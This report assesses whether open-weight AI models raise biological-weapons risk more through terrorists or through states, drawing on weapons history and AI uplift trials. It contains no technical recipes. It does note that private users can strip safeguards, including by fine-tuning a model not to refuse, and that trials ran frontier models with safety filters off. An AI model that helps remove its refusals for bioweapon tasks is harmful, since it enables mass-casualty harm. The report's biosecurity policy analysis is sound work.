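# Biological weapons and open-weight AI models: comparing the risk from terrorists with the risk from states

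## What are open-weight models, and who might use one to build a biological weapon?

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism, or a toxin from a living thing, used deliberately to harm people, animals or crops. Few people have ever had the skill to build one that works, and most of them worked for governments. AI companies, governments and biosecurity researchers now worry that AI models could change this by giving expert help to anyone who asks. They worry more about open-weight models, because anyone can download them and the developer can't take back the copies.

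People who worry that open-weight models could help someone build a biological weapon often have different dangers in mind. Some fear that a terrorist group or a lone attacker could get a weapon they couldn't otherwise have obtained. Others fear that a government's weapons programme could become faster, cheaper or more dangerous. A policy that works against the first danger may do nothing about the second, so it matters which is larger.

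### What changes when a developer releases the weights

The AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT consist mostly of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by setting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting them. Afterwards, the weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model.

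The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers. Users send in a question and get back an answer, and the developer can filter the questions, keep records, ban a user or switch the whole thing off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. (This is a lower bar than "open source". Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source asks for. For misuse the difference hardly matters, since the weights are the part that does the work.)

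There are many degrees of access in between, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, but the developer loses much of its control once the weights can be downloaded. It cannot recall the model, because copies are on machines it does not know about. It also cannot see what people do with those copies or stop them from changing the model, including by training it not to refuse dangerous requests. In its assessment of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), likewise noted that a user who runs a model privately can get around its safeguards, however well they resist cleverly worded prompts.

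People want open-weight models for these same properties. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on their phone. This works without a phone signal, which they would need to reach a model on a distant server.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are months behind the best closed models, and the gap has shrunk during 2026. The gap gives governments time to see what a new ability leads to while it is still behind filters, before anyone can download it. If it were five years, release would be a minor issue. In June, Zhang still gave the usual estimate of six months to a year. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which beat the best American models on some coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that US policymakers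 had until then taken comfort in a Chinese lag of six to twelve months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, gives the newest figure for the lag between open-weight and closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

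Three months is probably the low end. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* objected that this figure used a generous definition of catching up, and that closed developers hold back their strongest models. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with a closed model released six months earlier. In the spring, it had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

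The lag also varies by field. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a longer gap for hacking skills than Epoch AI had found for general ability. There is less evidence for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be "only a few months behind" two leading closed models on biological and cyber tasks. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that open-weight models are three to eight months behind the best closed models on sale, and further behind the leading companies' unreleased models.

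Most of the strongest open-weight models come from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Amazon, OpenAI and Google have also published weights, but by Raschka's figures the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. If every American company stopped releasing weights, the best downloadable model would still be as good as it is today.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the largest ones are too big to run on a laptop. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. A model of that size needs a rack of data-centre chips, which a government can easily afford to buy but an individual would have to rent.

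### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the increase in a person's or group's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using an AI model. The same idea applies to harmless tasks. If 20 out of 100 beginners could make a soufflé with a cookbook and the internet, and 50 out of 100 could do it with a chef on the telephone, the chef's uplift would be 30 percentage points. An uplift trial is an experiment that measures a model's uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet or another model.

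Now a second, equally good chef opens a telephone line. Its callers also do thirty points better than people using the cookbook, so the line has high uplift. But the town produces no more soufflés, because everybody could already call the first chef. Similarly, a model can have high uplift but a marginal risk close to zero. Marginal risk is the risk that one release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and experts already make possible.

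If the first chef refuses to discuss soufflés, though, the second line adds nearly the full thirty points. The usual argument about open-weight models follows the same reasoning. If the filters on closed models work, an open-weight model of the same ability adds a lot. If people can get past those filters, or if last month's open-weight model was almost as good, it adds little. Zhang notes that such comparisons need an agreed baseline, which is often hard to establish. Two analysts can accept the same trial results and still disagree about marginal risk because they are subtracting different baselines.

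### Wider access and a higher ceiling

AI could make biological weapons more dangerous in two ways. It could widen access, so that more people can do what only experts could do before, and it could raise the ceiling on what the most capable people can do. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) gave this distinction its standard form.

Sandbrink matched each effect to a type of AI. Chatbots mainly widen access, because they gather scattered knowledge, explain it to beginners and help when an experiment fails. How much they widen it depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues because written instructions convey it poorly. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genomes, to predict or design molecules or genomes. They mainly raise the ceiling of harm, and Sandbrink's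 worst case is a pathogen more harmful than anything in nature. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Sandbrink observed in 2023 that developers often published design tools openly, at a time when the strongest chatbots were closed.

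People understandably link wider access with terrorism, because terrorists have mostly lacked skill and a model that teaches well could supply it. Governments can hire virologists, but according to Sandbrink they have held back partly because biological weapons were not much use to them. The United States never put the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s into its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed its own troops. A tool that made such weapons more predictable would therefore matter to a military, though perhaps not to a cult that wants mass death.

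Wider access to expertise can also help states, though. Many governments have few virologists and would benefit from a chatbot that could teach the subject. Zhang reports that Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that its newest public model would help "moderately-resourced state programs". Sandbrink also expected the two kinds of AI to merge, with chatbots learning to operate design tools or becoming the best design tools themselves, which would give more people the ability to cause greater harm.

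### The range of actors

"Terrorists" and "states" are both broad categories. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) sorts possible attackers into five classes by people, facilities and money. The last column of the table below adds some historical cases, placed mainly by Righetti's spending figures.

| Class | People and facilities | Budget | Cases near this level |
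|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1–5 people, at most an undergraduate degree, basic home set-up | $10,000–$1 million | |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1–5 people with relevant PhDs, perhaps with access to a university facility | $10,000–$1 million | Bruce Ivins, suspect in the 2001 US anthrax letters |
| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant PhDs, moderately sophisticated facility | $1 million–$100 million | Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult (about $60 million) |
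| Moderately capable group | More than tens of relevant PhDs, purpose-built facilities, plausibly tied to a state | $10 million–$1 billion | South Africa ($30 million), Iraq ($80 million) |
| Highly capable group | World-class team, state-of-the-art facilities, probably tied to a state | $100 million–$10 billion | United States ($700 million), Soviet Union ($35 billion, above the band) |

The first two rows cover lone attackers, meaning one person, or up to five, acting without direction from an organisation or a state. Further down, the distinction between states and non-state groups is less clear. On these figures, Aum Shinrikyo spent twice as much as South Africa. The comparison is rough, since the cult's total covers all its weapons of mass destruction and South Africa's covers only its biological programme, but it shows that non-state groups are not necessarily poor.

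Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, is also hard to classify. He died before any trial. If the FBI was right about him, he acted alone, and Righetti lists him as a lone attacker. But he had a state's training and laboratory, so an open-weight model would have added very little to what he could already do. A government that expands its biological work, even for defence, also increases the number of people in his position, so some of the risk from lone attackers is a by-product of what states do.

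A group with a state sponsor is best classified by who gives the orders. It is part of the government's programme if it carries out the government's instructions, and an unusually well-funded non-state actor if it takes the government's money but picks its own targets. Outsiders will often be unable to tell which it is.

### Contagious and non-contagious agents

The agent matters at least as much as the attacker. Anthrax does not normally pass from one person to another, so an attack harms only the people directly exposed to it, and the toll depends on how much material the attacker has and how well it spreads. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people. A state with large stocks could kill many thousands in the same basic way. An attacker using a contagious virus would not need large stocks, because infected people would pass it to others.

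Righetti defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious pathogen that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years, such as the 2009 swine flu or Covid-19. Righetti's central guess is that an epidemic caused by an engineered virus would kill 2.5 million people (with a range from 100,000 to 10 million), which is 500,000 times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

Gaps this large dominate any calculation of expected deaths, meaning the probability of an event multiplied by the deaths it would cause. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people comes to 2,500 expected deaths a year, while a repeat of the anthrax letters every year comes to five. So an analyst who thinks mainly about contagious agents will reach very different conclusions about terrorism from one who thinks mainly about anthrax, even if they agree on everything else. The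 larger figure also depends on a kind of attack that has no track record.

States also have good reason to avoid a contagious weapon, because it may spread back to their own population. But a weapons programme can do harm even if nobody decides to use the weapon. Righetti lists accidental release and coercive threats as routes to harm alongside deliberate attack.

### Total risk and added risk

Arguments about terrorists and states often go wrong because one side is asking which actor poses the larger biological risk overall, while the other is asking which of the two risks grows more when a developer releases a model's weights.

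Suppose, using invented numbers, that state programmes account for 10,000 expected deaths a year and lone attackers for 1,000. If a release raises the state figure by 2 per cent and the lone-attacker figure by 50 per cent, it adds 200 expected deaths through states and 500 through lone attackers. States are still much the larger danger overall, but lone attackers account for more of the increase. If the release instead raised the state figure by 10 per cent, it would add 1,000 expected deaths through states, which would then account for more of both the total and the increase. Working out which group accounts for more of the increase therefore requires estimates of the existing risk from each group and of the percentage by which the release raises it.

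Righetti chose to study lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. That is a reason to expect a large proportional increase in the risk they pose, but it does not establish that they are more dangerous than states, and Righetti says that misuse by states needs a separate analysis. The relevant measure of risk depends on the decision being made. A health ministry stockpiling vaccines should consider the total risk from all attackers. A company deciding whether to publish its model's weights should consider how much risk publication would add.

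## What have states and terrorists done with biological weapons so far?

Governments are responsible for almost all the known deaths from biological weapons, and most of the victims died in one war. Terrorists have seldom tried to use these weapons and have killed very few people with them. The evidence on both is patchy. *What do we really know about the history of biological weapons use?* (2015) summarises a literature review by Seth Carus of the US National Defense University, who found that many reported attacks never happened, but that real uses were more common than many people realise, although they did limited harm.

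### State programmes

Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon?*, count about two dozen countries that have organised a biological weapons programme since 1900. Seven had one between the world wars, and the number peaked at ten in the late 1970s but is lower now. In April 2025 the US government accused Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes and Iran of still intending to develop agents, and it raised concerns about some of China's activities.

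Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. After the Second World War, most programmes belonged to intelligence and security services that wanted to assassinate people, which takes far less than an army would need. Cross and Carus know of only two countries, the United States and the Soviet Union, that developed the means to spread biological agents on a large scale.

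The Soviet programme was far bigger than any other. It lasted more than six decades, employed tens of thousands of people, and continued after the Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. According to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, by the end of the 1980s Biopreparat controlled three dozen institutes, plants and other facilities, and the government had created a level of secrecy above "Top Secret" to hide the programme.

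Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale. Its army attacked Chinese towns and villages with them during the Second World War. Almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese, most of them civilians. Nobody has a reliable count of the dead, and estimates range from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

Other states have used biological weapons secretly, on a small scale. The security services of Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) and South Africa both used biological agents against guerrillas, and outsiders learned of it only years later. South Africa's programme, Project Coast, ran from 1981 to 1995 and concentrated on poisons for killing enemies of the state at home and abroad, according to a background brief from the University of Bradford. Nobody knows how many people these two programmes killed, partly because both services also used chemical poisons. Cross and Carus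 think that other covert killings may have passed as natural deaths.

State weapons programmes can also kill by accident. In 1979 anthrax broke out near the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2000), attributes it to an accidental release from a nearby military laboratory. The outbreak killed 66 people, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat*. By a count that Righetti cites, terrorists killed nine people with biological weapons from 1970 to 2019, about a seventh of the Sverdlovsk death toll.

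### Terrorist attacks and plots

In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had a commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant food with salmonella, hoping to keep local people from voting in a county election. Nobody died, but about 750 people fell ill, more than in any other biological attack by a non-state group in the United States.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, was much more ambitious. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and believed that it should hasten the end of the world. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, which draws on other researchers' interviews with senior members, some of them on death row, describes the cult's biological weapons effort as the most extensive by any non-state group so far. In 1990 the cult sprayed what it believed was a deadly toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace.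 The authorities did not notice. In 1993 it tried again with anthrax. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples but did not test them for two years. As far as anyone knows, these attacks harmed no one, including the cult members who breathed in the material themselves.

Aum then relied on chemical weapons, which worked better. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 used sarin, a synthetic nerve agent. The terrorism researcher Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), counts 13 dead, while the Potomac Institute, a US research organisation, gives 12 dead and 5,500 injured. The attack is closer to being evidence that terrorists can't use biological weapons than proof that they can, although people often cite it as proof. The same group, with the same money, had failed with biological weapons before it succeeded with a chemical one.

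Jihadist groups have a similar record. Al-Qaeda was interested in biological weapons but is not known to have used them in an attack. Its branch in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the CIA officer who led operations against the bombers told Bergen that the explosions caused all the deaths and the gas caused none. Islamic State used chlorine bombs dozens of times and later made weak mustard gas. These attacks were also chemical rather than biological, and the gas killed few people. At its height Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but it never built an effective programme for weapons of mass destruction.

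Several would-be attackers have tried to make ricin, a toxin from castor beans. Police stopped three of them before they used it: an al-Qaeda-linked militant in Britain in 2003, an Islamic State supporter in Cologne in 2018 and a doctor in Gujarat, India, in 2025. The best-known ricin murder is that of Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian defector, in London in 1978. Bergen attributes it to the KGB or an allied intelligence service.

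The table leaves out the chemical attacks. It includes ricin because toxins from living things count as biological weapons, although Bergen groups ricin with chemical weapons.

| Biological case | Actor | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in China, Second World War | Japan | Thousands to hundreds of thousands |
| Covert killings, 1970s to 1990s | Rhodesia and South Africa | Unknown |
| Markov's murder, 1978 | Soviet or allied intelligence service | 1 |
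| Sverdlovsk accident, 1979 | Soviet Union | 66 |
| Oregon poisonings, 1984 | Rajneesh's followers | 0 (about 750 ill) |
| Spraying in and around Tokyo, 1990–1993 | Aum Shinrikyo | 0 |
| US anthrax letters, 2001 | A government scientist acting alone, according to the FBI | 5 |
| Ricin plots of 2003, 2018 and 2025 | Jihadist supporters | 0 |

### Why money did not buy success

If money were the main obstacle, the programmes that spent more should have achieved more. The Soviet Union and the United States, which had by far the largest budgets in Righetti's figures, did achieve the most, since they are the two countries that could have attacked a city.

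Among the smaller programs, higher spending did not consistently bring better results. Iraq spent more than Aum and built stockpiles it never used, while Aum's biological weapons hurt nobody. South Africa spent the least of the three and arguably got what it wanted, because it wanted tools for assassination. Even among the superpowers, the Soviet Union spent fifty times as much as the United States but got far less than fifty times the result.

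### Skill, organisation and secrecy

The leading explanation for these failures is that biological weapons depend on tacit knowledge, which secret programmes are bad at producing and passing on. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made this argument in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) and developed it in a book of the same title (2015). She and a colleague interviewed former weapons scientists, technicians and managers from the US and Soviet programmes. She concluded that a group can have the materials, equipment and scientific literature and still fail.

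Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gave a harmless example of tacit knowledge in the podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, from Hear This Idea. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists published measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western laboratories couldn't match, and some Western scientists thought the Soviets had made up the results. After the Soviet Union broke up, a former Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method, which involved a thread greased with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. Even after seeing this, the British needed about a year of practice to get the same results.

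Biology involves more of this kind of knowledge than most fields because living things vary and react to their surroundings. Experience with one organism may not help much with another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also found that civilian expertise did not transfer easily to weapons work. Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s, hired leading virologists and had experienced weapons scientists to train them, but the virologists still took about five years to learn the work. The Americans had no one to train them, and veterans of the US programme told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough about their agents to use them as weapons.

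Building a biological weapon also takes several kinds of expert, so it matters how a programme organises them. In a set of reviews of the book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*) describe the faults it identifies in the Soviet and American programmes. The Soviet programme suffered from rigid planning, rivalry between institutions and long distances between sites, and some of its staff faked results. American scientists could work more freely, but their programme was low priority, poorly coordinated and repeatedly reorganised.

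Secrecy makes these problems worse. To avoid discovery, a covert programme separates its staff and limits what each of them knows, so a scientist with a problem may not know that a colleague has already solved it. Leaders also tend to choose people they trust over people who are good at the job. Iraq replaced competent scientists with Ba'ath Party loyalists, and South Africa put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. Aum moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security and lost know-how in the move. According to Bleek, it dismantled its weapons facilities in 1990 because the police had arrested three of its leaders for land fraud and it expected a raid.

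Outsiders easily miss all this. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, Kathleen Vogel, who has worked with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, criticises threat assessments that concentrate on technology and neglect the people using it. Experts can make the same mistake. Soon after the anthrax letters, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said of course they could. When she asked him to go through the whole process, he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know at each stage, and by the end he had decided it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way.

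If this account is right, a chatbot that only supplies written knowledge removes one of the smaller obstacles. One that can also coach people through practical work could do more. Neither would do much about the problems that arise when a large organisation keeps its staff apart for secrecy. A lone attacker doesn't have those problems, but also has no experienced colleagues to learn from.

### Two objections

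Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who took part in the roundtable, admires the book but points out that it never defines success. An army wants a weapon it can store, aim and rely on, but somebody who only wants to kill a lot of people can do without most of that. Hymans's example is the Sverdlovsk leak, which might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. It happened years before the Soviets, by the book's account, tested an anthrax weapon on a large scale. South Africa's program also looks less like a failure when judged by its own aims, since death squads made extensive use of its assassination weapons.

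Some of the people who built these weapons also thought they worked. Bill Patrick, a scientist in the US programme, recalled that its test results showed "beyond a doubt" that biological weapons were strategic weapons, and surprised even the people who made the weapons.

I think Hymans is right about states. A government with a large programme could cause mass death well before its generals had a weapon they were happy with. But the anthrax released by accident at Sverdlovsk came from a military facility that built on decades of state work, so the accident doesn't show that a cult or a lone attacker could do the same.

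The other objection is that these groups may have failed because they were unusually badly run. Most of the known cases outside the superpowers involve a dictatorship, a cult or a security service with little scientific oversight. Bleek thinks Aum's troubles had as much to do with bungling as with the difficulty of the task. The head of Aum's biological work had studied virology at doctoral level but was working with bacteria. The cult's leader was prone to sudden enthusiasms, and members also looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. Bleek warns that a later group may be more competent.

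Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that secrecy brings bad management, because anyone who has to hide will put loyalty first. That is probably true of large groups, but it's less convincing for a handful of skilled friends who already trust one another. Bleek gives a better reason to doubt that competent management would have been enough. Aum failed at an early stage, and several later obstacles would probably have stopped it anyway. But Aum did not give up after its failures, and nobody was stopping it, so it could keep trying.

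### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 are the hardest case to classify as the work of terrorists or of a state. They went to journalists and members of Congress weeks after the attacks of 11 September and contained phrases such as "Death to America". President Bush's government took them as a sign that terrorists now had weapons of mass destruction. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army microbiologist, had sent them and had acted alone. A panel of the US National Research Council reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence could not by itself establish where the anthrax came from, so the case against Ivins also depends on the rest of the FBI's investigation.

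If the FBI was right about Ivins, the deadliest biological attack by a non-state actor since 1970 was the work of a man who had spent his career handling the organism in a government laboratory. His case would then fit the tacit knowledge account's emphasis on hands-on experience very well. It would fit the emphasis on teams badly, because one person with enough skill and the right workplace was able to make something that killed people.

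The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, though Ivins was one of the country's leading specialists. Bergen contrasts this with the 2016 attack on a nightclub in Orlando, where a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49. The comparison isn't quite fair, since someone who posts a few letters may not be trying to kill many people. The death toll from the letters therefore doesn't show how many people Ivins could have killed if he had tried to kill as many as he could.

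The figures depend heavily on how we classify Ivins. If he was a terrorist, he caused five of the nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. If we count his attack as a by-product of a state's biodefence work, terrorists with no such connection killed at most four people in those fifty years. The attack is best treated as an insider attack, and the obvious lesson is that governments need to be careful about whom they allow into their laboratories. Calling it a state attack would be wrong because no government ordered it, but using it as evidence of what outsiders can do would be a bigger mistake.

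### What such a short record can tell us

The history is good evidence about small attacks. People have tried to poison others with ricin and salmonella for decades and have killed very few people. If such attacks were easy and many people wanted to carry them out, we would have seen more deaths.

The record is much weaker evidence about large attacks. Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, Aum's and the anthrax letters. Two attempts are too few to give a success rate. No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, but that might well be true even if the risk were high.

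The table shows the probability of seeing no terrorist epidemics in the 56 years from 1970 to 2025, if the chance of one was the same every year. The last column uses Righetti's central guess of 2.5 million deaths.

| Chance of an epidemic each year | Chance of seeing none in 56 years | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,500 |
| 1% | 57% | 25,000 |
| 5% | 6% | 125,000 |

Half a century without such an attack would be rather surprising if the yearly chance were 5 per cent, so we can be fairly confident that the risk has been lower than that. But it is what we should expect at 0.1 per cent, and it is more likely than not even at 1 per cent. Those last two figures differ by 22,500 expected deaths a year, and we can't tell from history which is closer to the truth. Any precise estimate of this risk therefore rests mainly on judgement about who could carry out such an attack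 and who would want to. The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which people worried about AI deny.

The evidence on states has a different weakness, which is that almost all of it comes from the Second World War and the Cold War. Two states built biological weapons for mass killing, and at least one state was willing to use such weapons widely, but no state has ever released the kind of weapon that the superpowers developed. The US Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1993 that a large anthrax attack on Washington from an aircraft could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Righetti thinks an attack of that kind is plausible only for a group with at least moderate resources.

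We also can't be sure how many programmes exist. The Allies overestimated Germany's programme during the Second World War and had no idea how large Japan's was. US intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet programme in the last years of the Cold War. Cross and Carus report that a former director of the National Intelligence Council called this the most significant US intelligence failure of that period. In 2003 the United States overestimated Iraq's programme and invaded over weapons that Iraq no longer had. Weapons research looks much like civilian research from outside, so a small programme today could easily escape notice.

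Failed attacks can escape notice too, as Aum's did in 1990. People would notice an epidemic but might not recognise it as an attack. Seven years after Covid-19 appeared, there is still no agreement on whether it came from a laboratory or an animal market.

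## How much do current AI models help people who are not experts?

In 2024 the usual view was that a chatbot helped a beginner little more than a search engine did. RAND, a US research organisation, asked 45 people to plan a biological attack in teams, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well. The teams with a chatbot did not score significantly higher. An OpenAI exercise with 100 people also found no significant difference. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed both exercises in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and judged the evidence as a whole to be immature. In the most alarming study, students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, but there was no comparison group, so nobody could tell how well they would have done with the internet alone.

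Since then, researchers have run larger trials with better models. Novices with an AI model now do much better on hard written biology questions than novices with only the internet. In the laboratory, the benefit was small or uncertain, at least with 2025 models.

### Written questions and attack plans

The biggest effect comes from a trial by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and two universities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. (This is a different Zhang from the one who wrote about threat actors.) Ten people without a science background alternated between having AI models and having only the internet. The other 47 had a technical background, and most did a single long task, either with models or without. The longest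 tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

Novices with only the internet got about 5 per cent of the answers right, and novices with models got just over 17 per cent. Accuracy therefore rose a little more than threefold. The paper's headline figure, that the models made people 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds. Several of the tests were hard to score well on, because an answer counted only if the person picked out every true statement and no false ones. The novices with models beat experts without AI on three of the four sets of questions for which the researchers had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. About nine in ten of the novices with models gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, even though the main models in the trial were closed.

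On one long virology exercise, people who had the models did no better than people who did not, scoring 53 per cent against 58 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the models' advantage. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake. If they are right about the paper, a good part of the models' benefit on the other tasks may have come from helping people find the right information.

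People who have to write a whole attack plan seem to gain less. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had 527 people write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. About 139 of them worked on biology. They had taken at least one relevant university course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some writers used an unnamed AI model that Amazon tested before release, and experts scored the plans without knowing which writers had used it. The scores showed no material benefit in biology, where the benefit was the smallest of the four fields.

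An improvement counted as "material" here only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one.

The two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues asked questions with right answers, which a model can supply if it knows them. A plan has many parts, and a good answer on one of them helps little if the others are weak. Participants in RAND's exercise also had to write whole plans, and RAND found no significant benefit from using the models, though Gupta and colleagues point out that those models dated from the summer of 2023. Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

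### Work in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week laboratory study that Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025 to test whether AI helps novices with practical work. Righetti, whose classes of attacker and estimates of epidemic deaths appeared earlier, is one of the paper's senior authors. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had almost no laboratory experience. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

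The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to work out the steps themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, to join pieces of DNA and to produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent). Of the 76 people without, 5 did (6.6 per cent).

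Too few people finished for us to conclude that the models did not help. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that a person had to succeed at every core task to count, so one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they actually got, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled people's odds of finishing.

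The separate tasks are more informative, because more people succeeded at them. Among people with models, 69 per cent kept the cells alive to the required standard, against 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning the models hindered people) to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance, but it is still the best available estimate of how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices in a laboratory. The models probably raised the chance of success, and probably by less than a factor of three.

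*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial that points the same way. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, none with laboratory experience, tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, against one of the five who had only the internet. If the model had made no difference, its users would still have had a lead at least that big about a quarter of the time by chance. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the comparison less reliable. The paper's totals for second attempts do not add up, so only the first-attempt results are usable. Before the trial, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, but it frequently told volunteers to press a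 red button on equipment that did not have one.

### Why the two kinds of test give different answers

The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, and some results of the Active Site trial fit it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because it let them watch someone do the work. Of the participants with access to AI models, 40 per cent never uploaded a picture, so their models had no images of what had gone wrong.

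But the models also gave a lot of bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat records and notebooks from the task of joining pieces of DNA. Participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people with models had asked for the right materials but only 12 had finished the task, so the lab work seemed to be the problem. The new analysis found that many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people had tried something that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) finished, about twice the success rate that the original figures suggested. The higher rate probably overstates novices' lab skills a little, since people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the lab.

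Novices were also bad at getting good answers out of the models. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often beat novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49 per cent and the novices with models scored 25 per cent. Novices also found it hard to tell good answers from bad ones. When those using models said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time.

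An improvement in AI models that looks small on a written test could make a big difference in the laboratory, where one wrong step can ruin all the steps after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job has ten steps and the novice can't recognise bad advice. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time at each step, the novice gets good advice all the way through in about 35 per cent of cases. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, that rises to about 90 per cent. Real novices can notice a failure and try again, so the difference would be smaller.

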